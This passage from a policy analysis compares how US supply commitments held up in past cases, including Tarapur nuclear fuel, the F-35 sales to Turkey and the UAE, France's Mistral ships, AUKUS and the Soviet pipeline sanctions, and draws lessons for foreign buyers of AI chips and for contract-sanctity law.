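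The two sides even disagreed about how soon India would need the fuel. Gilinsky understood that India had enough to run the Tarapur reactors until early 1983. The State Department replied that the plant had nearly used up its fresh fuel by August 1979 and had been running below capacity to save what was left.

The House voted about three to one to block the exports, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Sale of Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980). But TIME's *Carter Pulls One Out* reported that the Senate supported Carter by 48 votes to 46. The shipments could go ahead because blocking them required both houses. If two senators had changed sides, the United States would have stopped supplying Tarapur that September.

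### Two legal arguments and a French substitute

After Carter's victory, India received only one of the two shipments, and it got no answer to an application it made in September 1980. Carter's administration had assured Congress that later shipments would have to meet the 1978 condition. In April 1981 American officials told an Indian delegation that they could not offer hope of more fuel, and suggested ending the agreement amicably.

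India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, argued in the lower house of parliament that a 1978 law could not apply retroactively to a 1963 agreement that had "the force of a treaty" (Lok Sabha, *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement*, 1981). He also said that some of the delays had been so long that they almost amounted to default.

By Rao's account, the American officials said that their own law required them to stop supplying fuel. They did not argue that the 1963 agreement allowed it. Each government was right within the legal system it relied on, because a later statute overrides an executive agreement in American law but not in international law. India had a strong legal claim but nowhere to enforce it, since the agreement had no arbitration clause. The agreement also did not require the United States to compensate India for fuel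 it failed to deliver.

Rao did not want to cancel the agreement, because it still had advantages for India. When Prime Minister Indira Gandhi visited Washington in July 1982, the United States proposed that France, which had no law like the 1978 Act, supply the fuel instead. The rest of the 1963 agreement, including the safeguards, would stay in place, so the United States could obey the Act without losing India's assurances.

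The talks stalled because France wanted some safeguards to continue after the agreement expired in 1993. Rao rejected this in the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house (*Oral Answers to Questions*, 1982). Another member said there that Tarapur was running at only 40 to 50 per cent of capacity. India and the United States amended their agreement on 30 November 1982, and French fuel arrived the following May. France also stopped supplying fuel after 1993, and India bought it from China and later Russia.

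The United States broke its promise to sell the fuel but helped India obtain it elsewhere. This reduced the damage, but the station had still spent years short of fuel, and India had learned that Congress could vote to override even a binding American agreement.

### What India bargained for in 2007

President George W. Bush wanted India as a strategic partner, and in 2006 Congress passed the Hyde Act, which let the president waive the full-scope condition for a new nuclear agreement. India would put its civilian reactors under permanent safeguards but keep its weapons programme outside them. Because the safeguards would be permanent, India first wanted protection against another Tarapur. The *U.S.-India Agreement for Cooperation Concerning Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* (2007), reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, differs from the 1963 agreement on almost every point that had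 caused trouble.

| Subject | 1963 agreement | 2007 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| American supply | "Will sell" all the enriched uranium Tarapur needs, up to a ceiling | Records a commitment to reliable supply; no quantity |
| Other suppliers | None allowed at Tarapur | In a disruption, the two governments would convene friendly suppliers such as Russia, France and Britain |
| Reserve | Only what efficient, continuous operation requires | The United States would support a strategic reserve for the lifetime of India's reactors |
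| Ending early | In narrow cases | Either side, on one year's written notice with reasons, after consultations |
| Returned material | Payment at the US domestic price | Payment of fair market value and the costs of removal |

India gave up a firm US duty to sell it fuel and received several ways to cope if the United States did not sell. The exchange was sensible because India had found the duty unenforceable. The United States would also join India in seeking a fuel-supply agreement with the IAEA. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal Advances* noted that other American nuclear agreements contained no comparable fuel assurances.

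The consultation clause covers the most likely cause of a break, another Indian nuclear test. Before ending the agreement, the two countries must consider whether the circumstances arose from a changed security environment or from similar actions by other states. If Pakistan or China tested first, for example, India could argue that its own test was a response, but the clause does not require the United States to accept that argument.

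Critics in India thought the protections were weaker than they looked. The strategic analyst Chellaney (2007), in *Text of U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Accord Released*, pointed out that the United States could suspend cooperation before the year's notice ran out. The agreement requires the United States to conclude first that consultations cannot resolve the problem, but leaves that judgment to the United States alone. He also objected that a government leaving the agreement did not have to arrange alternative supplies. The compensation clause offers even less protection, because it covers material that the United States takes back but not fuel that never arrives or electricity that a reactor cannot produce.

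The size of the reserve was also uncertain. In the Hyde Act, Congress wanted India to store no more than its reactors' "reasonable" operating needs, whereas the agreement referred to the reactors' lifetime. A chart by the Carnegie Endowment (2008) showed that the two governments had not agreed what "reasonable" meant. It also suggested that Indian officials believed they had gained a one-year cooling-off period, but American officials did not seem to accept this.

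India added its own protection in its safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The preamble, quoted in *Official Text of India-IAEA Safeguards Agreement Part I* (Chellaney, 2008), notes that India may take "corrective measures" to keep its civilian reactors running if foreign fuel supplies fail. The phrase is undefined, so India could use it to suggest that its assurances depend on supply, as it had over Tarapur, while other governments could insist that the safeguards are permanent.

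### Political commitments or legal duties?

On 10 September 2008 President Bush sent the agreement to Congress with a message that undercut the fuel assurances. In *Message to the Congress Transmitting the Proposed Agreement for Cooperation*, Bush (2008) said that the agreement recorded "certain political commitments" but did not make them legally binding because, like other American agreements of its kind, it was only a framework.

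India replied two days later that it would be guided by "the 123 Agreement alone", in a statement reproduced in *India reacts to Bush kick* (Varadarajan, 2008). 123 agreements are named after the section of American law that governs them. India meant that its rights came from the text both sides had negotiated, and that a president could not change them in a letter to his own legislature.

Both readings have some support. A binding agreement can contain passages that create no duty, and the fuel clause mostly describes what the United States has said it is willing to do. But India had insisted on moving the assurances from earlier political statements into the agreement, and doing so would have been largely pointless if it changed nothing.

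The administration had also told Congress that the assurances were meant for disruptions that were not India's fault, such as a trade war or an American company's failure to deliver. They were not meant to protect India from the consequences of a nuclear test. *Bush administration's answers to congressional questions on the U.S.-India nuclear deal* (Chellaney, 2008) quotes these written answers. The assurances therefore covered commercial disruptions, but much less clearly a political decision like the one that had cut off fuel to Tarapur.

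When Bush signed the law approving the agreement in October, he tried to reassure India that the law did not change the fuel commitments. But the law referred expressly to his September message, so Congress had approved the agreement on the American reading (Varadarajan 2008). India went ahead anyway. The countries that control most nuclear exports had just exempted India from their full-scope rule, so it could buy uranium from Russia, Kazakhstan, France and others. Having several suppliers protected India better than winning the argument over one clause would have.

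### Equal terms for the UAE and a fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The UAE protected itself against a different risk, that a neighbour would later get a better deal. It gave up uranium enrichment to obtain its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States. In that agreement, the United States confirmed that the UAE's terms would be no less favourable than those of any other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons. If another such country obtains better terms, the UAE can ask for the details and for talks on amending its own agreement.

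The equal-terms provision entitles the UAE only to talks, not to fuel. But an outsider can check it by comparing two agreements, which is easier than judging whether a government has "supported" reliable supply. The provision also makes it harder for Washington to treat one partner as a special case. The UAE's non-binding chip framework, as published, has no such provision, so if Saudi Arabia received better chip terms, the UAE could complain but would have no text to cite.

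Kazakhstan hosts a nuclear fuel reserve that no single supplier government controls. The IAEA owns the reserve, which holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough for one full load of a large reactor. Governments and private donors paid for it, and the uranium arrived in 2019. A country can buy from the reserve at the market price if its supply has failed and it cannot obtain fuel commercially or from another government. The country must also have full-scope safeguards, and the IAEA must have found no diversion of its declared material.

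Because the IAEA set these conditions in advance, the United States cannot refuse a qualifying buyer just because relations have worsened. But the bank is small, and Kazakhstan is landlocked, so shipments normally have to cross Russia or China. The buyer also needs someone to turn the uranium into fuel assemblies that fit its reactor. India could not use the bank at all, because it still has facilities outside safeguards and the bank serves only countries that already meet this main condition of supply.

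### How far the comparison with chips holds

Tarapur closely parallels the situation of a foreign chip buyer. India built an expensive plant that depended on a product the United States dominated, and it needed American approval for each new shipment. It gave security assurances in return and kept them, but the United States added conditions because of something India had done elsewhere. Similarly, if Congress banned chip sales to a country after chips leaked from one company there, the ban could cut off other companies that had kept theirs secure. Even a binding agreement with the president would not prevent the ban.

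Fuel and chips age differently, however. A reactor eventually stops without new fuel, but uranium keeps for decades. Tarapur used about 20 tonnes a year, so a reserve of 200 tonnes would have lasted ten years. Chips keep working after deliveries end, which gives their owner more time, but storing new ones for later makes little sense because much faster models replace them within a few years. Nvidia's leading data-centre chip of 2016, the P100, performs about 21 trillion 16-bit operations a second, roughly a fiftieth of what the H100 of 2022 can do.

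A substitute supplier is also harder to find for chips than for nuclear fuel. France could enrich uranium that worked in American-built reactors and was free to sell it. No country outside American influence makes large numbers of chips as good as Nvidia's, and AMD's chips need the same licences. A chip bank modelled on the fuel bank in Kazakhstan would have to replace its stock every few years, and the replacements would need American permission unless Washington had approved them in advance.

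India's strongest source of leverage would also be weaker for a chip buyer. A government that lost access could threaten to drop its security assurances and open its data centres to Chinese customers. That would worry the US government at first, but the threat would weaken as the chips aged, whereas plutonium from Tarapur will remain usable in weapons for thousands of years.

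## Fighter jets, warships and submarines: paid-for weapons that can be withheld

India had no right to compensation for the fuel that never reached Tarapur. Buyers of major weapons often have more money at risk, because they pay in instalments for years before anything arrives, and some also help to build the weapon. The supplier's government can usually still withhold the finished product. The contract then largely determines what happens to the money. When France refused to hand over two warships in 2015, Russia recovered all its advance payments. The United States expelled Turkey from a fighter programme in 2019, and Turkey still has neither the jets nor any announced refund.

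### Turkey: a parts maker that lost its jets

Turkey joined the development of the F-35, an American stealth fighter, in 2002 and planned to buy up to 100. Turkish companies also made more than 900 components for the jet and had an estimated 6 to 7 per cent of the programme's industrial work (Newdick, 2026, *Turkey’s F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s*). President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan has said Turkey paid about $1.4 billion.

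In July 2019 Turkey began receiving S-400 air defence systems from Russia. US officials feared that the S-400's radars could collect data on how to detect the F-35, and that Russian technicians would see that data. They expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme within days. Turkey had formally taken delivery of its first F-35 at a ceremony in Texas a year earlier, but its jets had stayed in the United States while its pilots trained, so the US government only had to keep them there. The US Air Force later bought several jets built for Turkey.

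Both sides lost money. The Pentagon estimated in 2019 that Turkish companies would lose more than $9 billion of future work and that the United States would spend $500 million to $600 million to move production elsewhere. The Pentagon kept buying Turkish parts until about 2022 because it first had to find and approve other manufacturers.

Turkey's factories were a hostage in the economic sense. They gave Turkish companies nearly three more years of orders but did not get Turkey its jets, because other companies could learn to make the parts. For one large section, the centre fuselage, Turkey was only the second source. A parts maker without a substitute would be much harder to expel. TSMC is in that position as the maker of Nvidia's best chips, but no Gulf buyer supplies anything as hard to replace.

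Erdoğan suggested in 2021 that Turkey's money could go towards older F-16 fighters instead, and officials from the two countries discussed the dispute that year. Neither government had announced a refund by early December 2026. Turkey had joined as a partner under a memorandum among the participating countries, so it had no ordinary sales contract that set a price to be repaid if the jets did not arrive.

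Congress made Turkey's expulsion from the F-35 programme harder to reverse. Section 1245 of the defence act for 2020 bars the transfer of F-35s to Turkey while it possesses the S-400. The administration must also certify to Congress that Turkey has met the conditions, and then wait before transferring any jets.

On 1 December 2026 President Trump said that Turkey had agreed to get rid of the S-400s and that the United States would supply the jets. The State Department told Newdick that its position had not changed. Turkey had not named a country that would take the S-400s, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to verify their transfer before going ahead. Trump's statement may help Turkey politically, but it cannot waive a statute.

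Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump says US will supply F-35 jets to Türkiye* reports that the Turkish defence minister, Yaşar Güler, asked for the original 100 aircraft on the initial contract terms. If Washington agreed, Turkey might receive aircraft worth what it had paid. It would still have waited more than seven years, and its companies would have to win back work that others now do.

### The UAE: a signed sale that stalled

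The UAE bought the same fighter through a more conventional arrangement, with the US government as the seller. It signed letters of agreement on 20 January 2021, about an hour before President Biden took office, according to Air Force Times (2021), although *United Arab Emirates Embassy in Washington, DC Statement on Letters of Agreement* (2021) gives the date as 19 January.

The letters set out costs, technical specifications and expected delivery schedules. The package was worth about $23 billion: up to 50 F-35s for $10.4 billion, 18 drones for nearly $3 billion, and munitions for $10 billion. The Senate had already rejected an attempt to block it. On paper, the UAE had more certainty than any chip buyer has received.

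Even after a sale is signed, American law gives the buyer a stronger claim to its money than to the weapons. Under the Arms Export Control Act, every sale of this kind must allow the United States to cancel or suspend it in unusual or compelling circumstances if the national interest requires. The act also authorises refunds of money that the government has already passed on to contractors, but Congress still has to provide the funds.

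A buyer can also wait decades for a refund. Iran had paid into a fund for American weapons before its 1979 revolution, and the United States returned the remaining $400 million only in January 2016, with $1.3 billion in interest, to settle a claim Iran had brought before a tribunal in The Hague. Without that tribunal, Iran would have had little chance of recovering anything from a hostile government.

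The Biden administration put the sale to the UAE under review within days (Janes, 2021) and confirmed in April that it would proceed, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE and the F-35*. But the two governments still had to agree on how the UAE could use the jets and would protect their technology. It was the UAE that suspended the talks, in December 2021, citing "technical requirements, sovereign operational restrictions, and cost/benefit analysis".

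Ghantous and Pamuk (2021), citing a person briefed on the negotiations, reported for Reuters that the disagreements concerned how the UAE could deploy the aircraft and how much of their advanced technology it could use. A Gulf source complained that the Americans wanted to sell the planes but "tie their hands". American officials also wanted to preserve Israel's military advantage over its neighbours. Flying's *UAE Says It Will Suspend Talks to Purchase F-35s from US* adds that strict rules to keep the technology from China were reportedly a key factor.

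Washington replied that it was still ready to sell. Each government could therefore claim that it had kept its word, and neither owed the other anything for a breach. Gosselin-Malo (2024), in *Emirati F-35 prospects languish amid high-stakes Chinese, US courting*, found no breakthrough more than two years later. A similar dispute over software source code had held up the UAE's purchase of F-16s from 1998 to 2000, but the two sides settled it.

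The UAE could walk away because it had another supplier. It ordered 80 French Rafale fighters in the same month, though an Emirati official said they were not a substitute for the F-35. Rahman and Rose (2026) reported in *UAE and France deepen defence ties with Rafale F5 fighter-jet deal* that the UAE made a further deal with France in October 2026 involving the F5, a newer version of the Rafale. French weapons can also depend on American permission. France's audit office, the Cour des comptes, noted in *Le soutien aux exportations de matériel militaire* (2023) that American licence refusals had blocked some French exports containing US parts, and it advised companies to design weapons without such parts.

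A chip buyer has no alternative like the Rafale, so it would find American security conditions harder to refuse after signing. It should try to settle those conditions before it agrees on a price or starts building. The G42 and Humain approvals of November 2025 followed the riskier order, with the Commerce Department announcing the number of chips while it was still discussing the requirements with the companies.

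### France pays Russia for two undelivered ships

In 2011 Russia ordered two Mistral-class ships from the French state-controlled shipbuilder DCNS, later renamed Naval Group. Each could carry 16 helicopters, 70 armoured vehicles and 450 troops. The two governments signed an agreement on the deal in January, and DCNS signed a commercial contract with the Russian arms trader Rosoboronexport in June. Adding landing craft raised the contract price to €1.2 billion. The ships were due for delivery in November 2014 and November 2015.

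Russia paid as the work progressed, and by October 2014 it had paid €892.9 million, 74 per cent of the price, without receiving either ship. Russia had annexed Crimea in March and was supporting separatists in eastern Ukraine, and on 3 September President François Hollande announced that conditions were not right for delivering the first ship.

France could not use the European Union's new arms embargo to justify withholding delivery, because the embargo covered only contracts signed after 1 August 2014. The French government conceded this in the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi autorisant l’approbation de l’accord sous forme d’échange de lettres* (2015). In *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires étrangères*, del Picchia (2015) explained to the French Senate that neither the agreement nor the contract reduced France's obligations if circumstances changed.

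In November 2014 the French government postponed its decision on DCNS's export licence without refusing it, so DCNS still had to perform the contract but could not legally deliver. It risked losing €1.5 billion to €2 billion. DCNS was insured against its own government refusing the licence through Coface, a French company that managed export guarantees for the state. The French government therefore bore most of the cost of its own decision, which rarely happens when BIS revokes a chip licence.

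Russia also had some leverage. The agreement between the governments allowed a dispute to go to arbitration, which could have taken years. France could not have resold the ships during that time, and looking after them cost about €2 million a month. The two presidents opened negotiations in February 2015, and their governments settled on 5 August. France paid the same day because Russia had made immediate payment a condition.

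| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Contract price, with additions | €1,206 million |
| Russia's payments before it stopped in October 2014 | €892.9 million |
| Russia's opening demand in the talks | About €1,200 million |
| Settlement paid by France | €949.75 million |
| Price of the resale to Egypt | €950–960 million |
| Total cost to France, according to its audit office | €409 million |

The settlement returned Russia's advance payments and added €56.8 million for training crews, sending experts and developing special equipment. It included no interest or penalties, and nothing for adapting helicopters to the ships or preparing a naval base in Vladivostok for them. Russia had asked for a veto over resale, but accepted that France would only have to inform it in writing.

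France sold both ships to Egypt, and DCNS announced on 10 October that it had signed the contract, according to Esteve (2015). *Avis présenté au nom de la commission des finances* (De Legge, 2015) showed that France would lose money, although Hollande maintained that it would not, since Egypt was paying about as much as Russia had received. France had given back the money meant to pay for building the ships, so the state had to compensate the builders through Coface. Part of Egypt's price also paid for new services such as training.

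De Legge provisionally estimated losses of €200 million to €250 million for the state and about €150 million for industry. The audit office later put the total at €409 million, slightly above the sum of those estimates, but did not explain its calculation (Tran 2023, *The French Mistral*). Breaking its promise cost France about a third of the contract price, even though it found another buyer within weeks.

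France withheld the ships despite that price, but it did give a refund. Withholding them also damaged France's reputation less than some French politicians had feared. They had argued for delivery to show that France was a reliable supplier, but the United States, Poland and the Baltic states were pressing it not to deliver. Breaking the contract may have improved France's standing with those allies. Del Picchia doubted that it had harmed French arms exports, which were heading for a record year.

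A chip buyer with the same contract would have less leverage in one respect, because a chipmaker can immediately sell undelivered chips to someone else. A long dispute would therefore cost the chipmaker much less than two empty warships cost France. This would make arbitration and a refund backed by the supplier's government even more important.

### AUKUS: paying for shipyards before buying submarines

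Australia plans to buy three American Virginia-class nuclear-powered submarines from the early 2030s under AUKUS, a defence partnership with the United States and Britain. It will later build a new type with Britain. The South China Morning Post's *Australia ramps up Aukus funding with US$3.2 billion for nuclear submarine yard* (2026) puts the total cost at up to US$250 billion over 30 years.

Australia also promised $3 billion to expand American submarine yards, with $2 billion due by the end of 2025. It had paid about $1 billion by that July. The money is a contribution to American industry, not a deposit on a submarine, and no published term entitles Australia to a refund if the United States never sells it one.

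The payment still has a purpose, because limited shipyard capacity is the main obstacle. The yards have recently built about 1.2 Virginia-class submarines a year. The US Navy wants two a year for itself, and supplying Australia as well would require about 2.3.

Congress authorised the sale of submarines to Australia in December 2023 but attached conditions. At least 270 days before a transfer, the president must certify that it will not degrade America's undersea capabilities and that it serves American foreign policy and security interests. The president must also certify that the United States is investing enough in building and repairing submarines to meet its own needs and those of AUKUS, and that Australia is ready to operate them. Australia controls only its own readiness, so it could pay in full and train its crews but still receive no submarines because American shipyards were behind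 schedule.

In August 2024 Australia, Britain and the United States signed a binding agreement on sharing naval nuclear technology. It runs until the end of 2075, but any of them can leave on one year's notice. Cooperation must not harm the ability of the United States and Britain to meet their own military needs. Australia agreed to indemnify both against certain nuclear risks, but the agreement gives it no compensation if a submarine is not delivered. President Biden told Congress that the governments had recorded further "political commitments" in a separate, non-binding document. President Bush used the same term in 2008 for American assurances of nuclear fuel supplies to India.

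When Australia joined AUKUS in 2021, it dropped a submarine contract with France's Naval Group, and the following year it agreed to pay the company €555 million for ending it. The United States could leave AUKUS without paying a comparable amount.

The Pentagon reviewed AUKUS from June to December 2025 and recommended ways to strengthen it, in line with President Trump's instruction to go "full steam ahead", but did not publish the review. The most visible change since then came in June 2026, when the three defence ministers revised the submarine sale. *U.S. Commits to Sale of 3 In-Service Virginia Nuclear Subs to Australia* (Kent, 2026) reported that Australia would now buy three in-service submarines instead of two used and one new.

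The ministers' wording was weaker than Kent's headline. They "welcomed the proposed approach", which "would enable" Australia to acquire the submarines. Richard Marles, the Australian defence minister, said the change would simplify operations because the fleet would contain fewer types. But a used submarine has fewer years of service left, and the US Navy would have to give up a third vessel already in service. The president who must certify the first transfer will probably take office in January 2029 or later.

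If no submarine came, Australia would still have an improved naval base, trained crews, and its own shipyard, for which it announced another US$3.2 billion in July 2026. It would also have American submarines nearby, since the United States plans to rotate up to four through a base in Western Australia from 2027. *Pentagon announces first US submarine joining Submarine Rotational Force-West* (Ceder, 2026) names the USS *Colorado* as the first. These submarines would help deter China, but Washington would command them, so an Australian government that wanted to act alone could not use them.

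The rotations make it easier for Washington to keep its submarines, because it can say that Australia is protected anyway. But the US Navy also wants the base, and Australia could restrict access to it if the sale collapsed. That gives Australia more leverage than the $3 billion, which the American yards will already have spent.

### What a buyer still needs after delivery

A buyer can lose much of the value of weapons it has already received if the supplier stops supporting them. An F-35 needs a steady supply of spare parts, and most operators draw on a common stock that the United States manages. The jet also needs software updates and mission data, the files that help it recognise enemy radars and missiles. Laboratories at an American air base in Florida prepare these files for most foreign users, though some of the staff come from the users' own armed forces.

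The jet would still fly without new mission data, but it would become worse at identifying new threats. A lack of spare parts would gradually ground more of the fleet. Israel negotiated more freedom than other buyers to install its own systems and maintain its own jets, so how much a buyer depends on the seller is partly negotiable.

In early 2025 some European politicians and commentators suggested that the F-35 had a "kill switch", a hidden way to disable it remotely. The Pentagon's F-35 office denied this, and nobody has published evidence that one exists. Most buyers can't rule it out for themselves because they can't inspect all the software. But the United States would hardly need one, because it can openly withhold parts and updates.

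Cutting off supplies can work slowly. Iran received 79 American F-14 fighters before the 1979 revolution ended official supplies. It kept some of them flying for more than 40 years by smuggling parts, making its own and stripping grounded aircraft, but it never had the full fleet available.

A Virginia-class reactor carries enough fuel for the submarine's whole life, so Australia would not face India's problem at Tarapur, but it would still need American parts and expertise. In August 2026 Australia hired the American company Lockheed Martin, which also makes the F-35, to build up Australia's ability to integrate the submarines' combat systems. Seapower Magazine's *Lockheed Martin Partners with Australian Submarine Agency on Combat Systems Integration* (2026) gives the price as A$26.5 million over two years and says that American specialists will support the Australian engineers. The contract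 should eventually reduce Australia's dependence on the United States.

AI chips need less support than fighters. They need drivers, the software that lets a computer use the chip, but an installed driver keeps working without Nvidia's help. If Nvidia stopped providing updates, the owner would miss security fixes, and newer AI software might eventually not run on the chips. Broken chips are also less disruptive than broken aircraft parts, because a data centre that loses 5 per cent of its chips can usually keep using the rest, whereas a fighter may be grounded for lack of one component.

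Claims that chips contain a kill switch, like those about the F-35, remain unproven. After China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about the H20 in 2025, the company said that its chips contained no kill switches or back doors.

Replacement is a bigger problem for chip owners than repair, because chips become outdated much faster than fighters do. The United States could therefore push a buyer out of advanced AI within a few years by withholding new chips, even if it kept supplying updates for the old ones.

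## The Soviet gas pipeline and the law protecting existing export contracts

The European arms embargo that spared France's warship contract in 2014 followed contract sanctity, the principle that new export controls should not stop deliveries already under contract. The United States wrote a version of this principle into its export-control law in 1985, after trying to stop European companies from delivering equipment they had already sold to the Soviet Union. Congress repealed that protection in 2018, and the law that now governs AI chips has no equivalent.

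### American controls on European factories

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was building a pipeline of about 4,500 kilometres to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European banks lent much of the money, and European companies supplied pipes, turbines and the compressors that push gas along the line. Many of the turbines needed rotors that the American company General Electric (GE) had designed.

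Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, and President Reagan held Moscow partly responsible. From 30 December he banned American exports of equipment for the pipeline. The ban kept GE from sending its rotors to the European companies that were to supply the compressors (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Caterpillar lost a $90 million order for pipelaying machines to its Japanese rival Komatsu.

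The ban left a large gap, because the French company Alsthom-Atlantique had a licence from GE to make the same rotors. American officials considered extending the controls to Europe, but an internal paper, *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30 1981 Sanctions*, warned that their legal authority over licensees was "murky". The Treasury feared that courts in allied countries would make the controls unenforceable. In June 1982 Reagan extended them anyway, to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made oil and gas equipment under American licences.

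Washington based its claim over licensees on their own contracts. According to another brief by the Congressional Research Service (1982), American companies that sold or licensed technology abroad had since the early 1950s required the recipient to follow US rules on sales to third countries. European companies had given this assurance without limiting it to existing rules, and Washington now applied it to a rule that did not exist when they signed.

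The European Community (1982) called for the sanctions to be withdrawn and argued that goods and technology have no nationality that could give the United States authority over whoever holds them. European governments also noticed that Reagan was extending an agreement to sell American grain to the Soviet Union that summer.

### Dresser France and the Sensor judgment

Dresser France, a subsidiary of Dresser Industries in Dallas, agreed in September 1981 to make 21 compressors for the pipeline. The June controls forbade it to deliver them. On 23 August 1982 the French government ordered it to continue making and shipping them. The Heritage Foundation (1982), which supported the American sanctions, blamed this order for renewed strains with Europe. The Christian Science Monitor's *US readies pipeline penalties* (1982) reported that French opposition parties thought the order might be illegal.

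Dresser sued in Washington the same day to prevent penalties, according to an order by Judge Green, but another judge refused emergency relief. Three finished compressors left the port of Le Havre on 26 August. The US Commerce Department immediately barred Dresser France from receiving American goods, services or technology, and did the same to Creusot-Loire, a French prime contractor for the pipeline. To comply with the American rules, Dresser Industries also changed an electronic key in Pittsburgh, which cut its French engineers off from design data they used every day. European cloud customers now fear being cut off in much the same way.

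Within days Reagan softened the penalties to avoid a serious breach with the allies, as NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. softens ban* reported. The ban on dealings with the French companies now covered only oil and gas equipment and technology. But the U.S. Department of Commerce's *International Trade Administration, Department of Commerce Orders to U.S. Foreign Subsidiaries* (1982) also includes orders against companies in Italy, West Germany and Britain.

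The Soviet buyer received its compressors because they were already in France and the French government was willing to compel delivery. France could not have ordered GE to send rotors from the United States. Likewise, a government that hosts an American-owned data centre could try to keep the machines running, but it could not order Nvidia to export the next generation of chips.

In the Netherlands, a private buyer obtained a similar court order. According to Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*, a French company had agreed to buy 2,400 strings of geophones, sensors used to search for oil and gas, for delivery to the Soviet Union. The seller, Sensor, a Dutch company with an American parent, told the buyer that it could not deliver because it had to respect the June embargo.

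In *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982), decided on 17 September, the court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver. Dutch law governed the contract, so the American embargo could excuse Sensor only if international law allowed the United States to regulate the sale. The court considered three possible grounds:

- Nationality did not help, because under a 1956 treaty between the two countries a company formed under Dutch law was Dutch, whoever owned it.
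- A state may sometimes regulate conduct abroad to protect its own security, but the court did not think that this embargo, which served foreign policy, qualified.
- A state may also act against conduct abroad that has direct and unlawful effects on its territory. A Dutch company's sale of geophones to the Soviet Union had no such effects in the United States.

The judgment confirmed the Treasury's fear, although a single judge issued it in emergency proceedings and it did not bind other courts. Obeying it also exposed Sensor to American penalties.

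### Why Reagan lifted the controls

Reagan lifted the controls on 13 November 1982, while Poland was still under martial law. He announced that the allies had agreed on a common economic policy towards the Soviet Union, under which they would strengthen controls on strategic goods, try to harmonise their export credits, and sign no new Soviet gas contracts while they studied other sources of energy. France said at once it was not a party to any such agreement.

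The agreement gave Reagan a respectable way to end a policy that was damaging the alliance more than the pipeline. The CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* judged that the Soviet Union would most probably use 40 rotors made by Alsthom-Atlantique, and that its next most likely choice was to get Western help in making rotors for its own turbines. The paper expected the Soviet Union to face much difficulty only if it had to rely mainly on its own resources. Soviet gas began reaching France through the new line in early 1984.

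### What Congress protected in 1985

American exporters complained that the sanctions had made them look like unreliable suppliers. After three years of argument, Congress limited the president's power to impose controls for foreign-policy reasons in the *Export Administration Amendments Act of 1985*. The president could no longer "prohibit or curtail" exports under a contract signed before he reported to Congress his intention to impose the control. The same protection applied to exports under a licence already issued, whereas BIS can now revoke a licence without notice.

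To break existing contracts, the president had to certify to Congress that three conditions held:

- "a breach of the peace" posed a serious and direct threat to the strategic interest of the United States;
- stopping the exports would help to remedy the situation;
- the controls would last only as long as the direct threat.

The pipeline controls would have had trouble meeting these conditions, because martial law was a crackdown by Poland's own government and stopping compressors was unlikely to end it. But the president himself would have judged whether the conditions were met. In a memorandum filed with Roberts (1985), *Enrolled Bill S. 883*, the budget office told Reagan that the exception was "sufficiently broad" to let him break contracts when strategic interests were at risk. If the exception did not apply, he could still ask Congress to authorise the controls by law.

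Congress limited the protection to controls imposed "under this section", meaning the section on foreign policy, so it did not cover national-security controls. Those fell under a separate section, on goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential. The distinction makes sense because a computer that guides missiles is just as dangerous if the buyer ordered it before the ban, while a government can more easily exempt old orders from a sanction meant to express disapproval. Many members of Congress also wanted tighter controls on Soviet access to American technology, and they strengthened those controls in the same act.

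John Roberts, then a White House lawyer and later Chief Justice, pointed out a larger gap. The limits applied only to controls under the export-control act, so the president could avoid them by using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets him restrict trade after declaring a national emergency. Just six months later, Reagan used the emergency powers law to ban most trade with Libya and forbid Americans to keep working on existing contracts for projects there.

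Howard Berman, a Democratic congressman, opposed contract sanctity because he thought it would deprive the government of a valuable tool. Czinkota and Marciel replied in *Trade Sanctions vs. Contract Sanctity* (1984) that trade sanctions had rarely been effective. The pipeline supports their view, but Berman had a point about speed, because a ban that spares all existing contracts may take years to hurt its target. A buyer that expects a ban can also hurry to sign long contracts first.

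### The farm rule and its 270 days

After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter stopped 17 million tonnes of grain sales to the Soviet Union in January 1980. He let another 8 million tonnes go ahead because the United States had promised in a 1975 agreement not to block them. The Soviet Union received those 8 million tonnes under this access commitment even though relations had collapsed.

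Reagan ended the embargo in 1981, and in January 1983 he signed a contract-sanctity rule for farm exports that Congress had passed. Under the current version, the president may not stop an agricultural export if the contract was signed before he announced the restriction and requires delivery within 270 days after trade is suspended. The time limit protects roughly one season's sales without letting a ten-year contract exempt years of exports from an embargo.

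This rule applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so unlike the 1985 protection, it is not confined to foreign-policy controls. But the president may still stop the exports during a period for which he has declared a national emergency or Congress has declared war. The United States usually has dozens of declared emergencies in force, some of them decades old. A court might require the emergency to be related to the embargo, but Congress did not write that condition into the rule.

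Under the U.S. Code's *Agricultural embargo protection*, the government also compensates American farmers in certain cases when it restricts a farm export to a country without stopping all exports there, but the foreign buyer gets nothing. Congress has declared in the U.S. Code's *Contract sanctity and producer embargo protection* (2021) that the United States should restrict farm exports only in "the most compelling circumstances".

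Other industries have found this protection harder to get. A U.S. House committee report on the *Selective Agricultural Embargoes Act of 1999* proposed extending the 270-day rule to fertiliser, but the rule still covers only agricultural commodities.

### The 2018 Act and goods in transit

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 contains no equivalent of either rule. Notes to the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter list the sections of the old law that Congress repealed, including the one with the 1985 protection. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* gives the president power to control exports, with no exception for contracts already signed. Under the U.S. Code's *Transition Provisions*, licences and rules from before the Act remained valid until officials changed or cancelled them.

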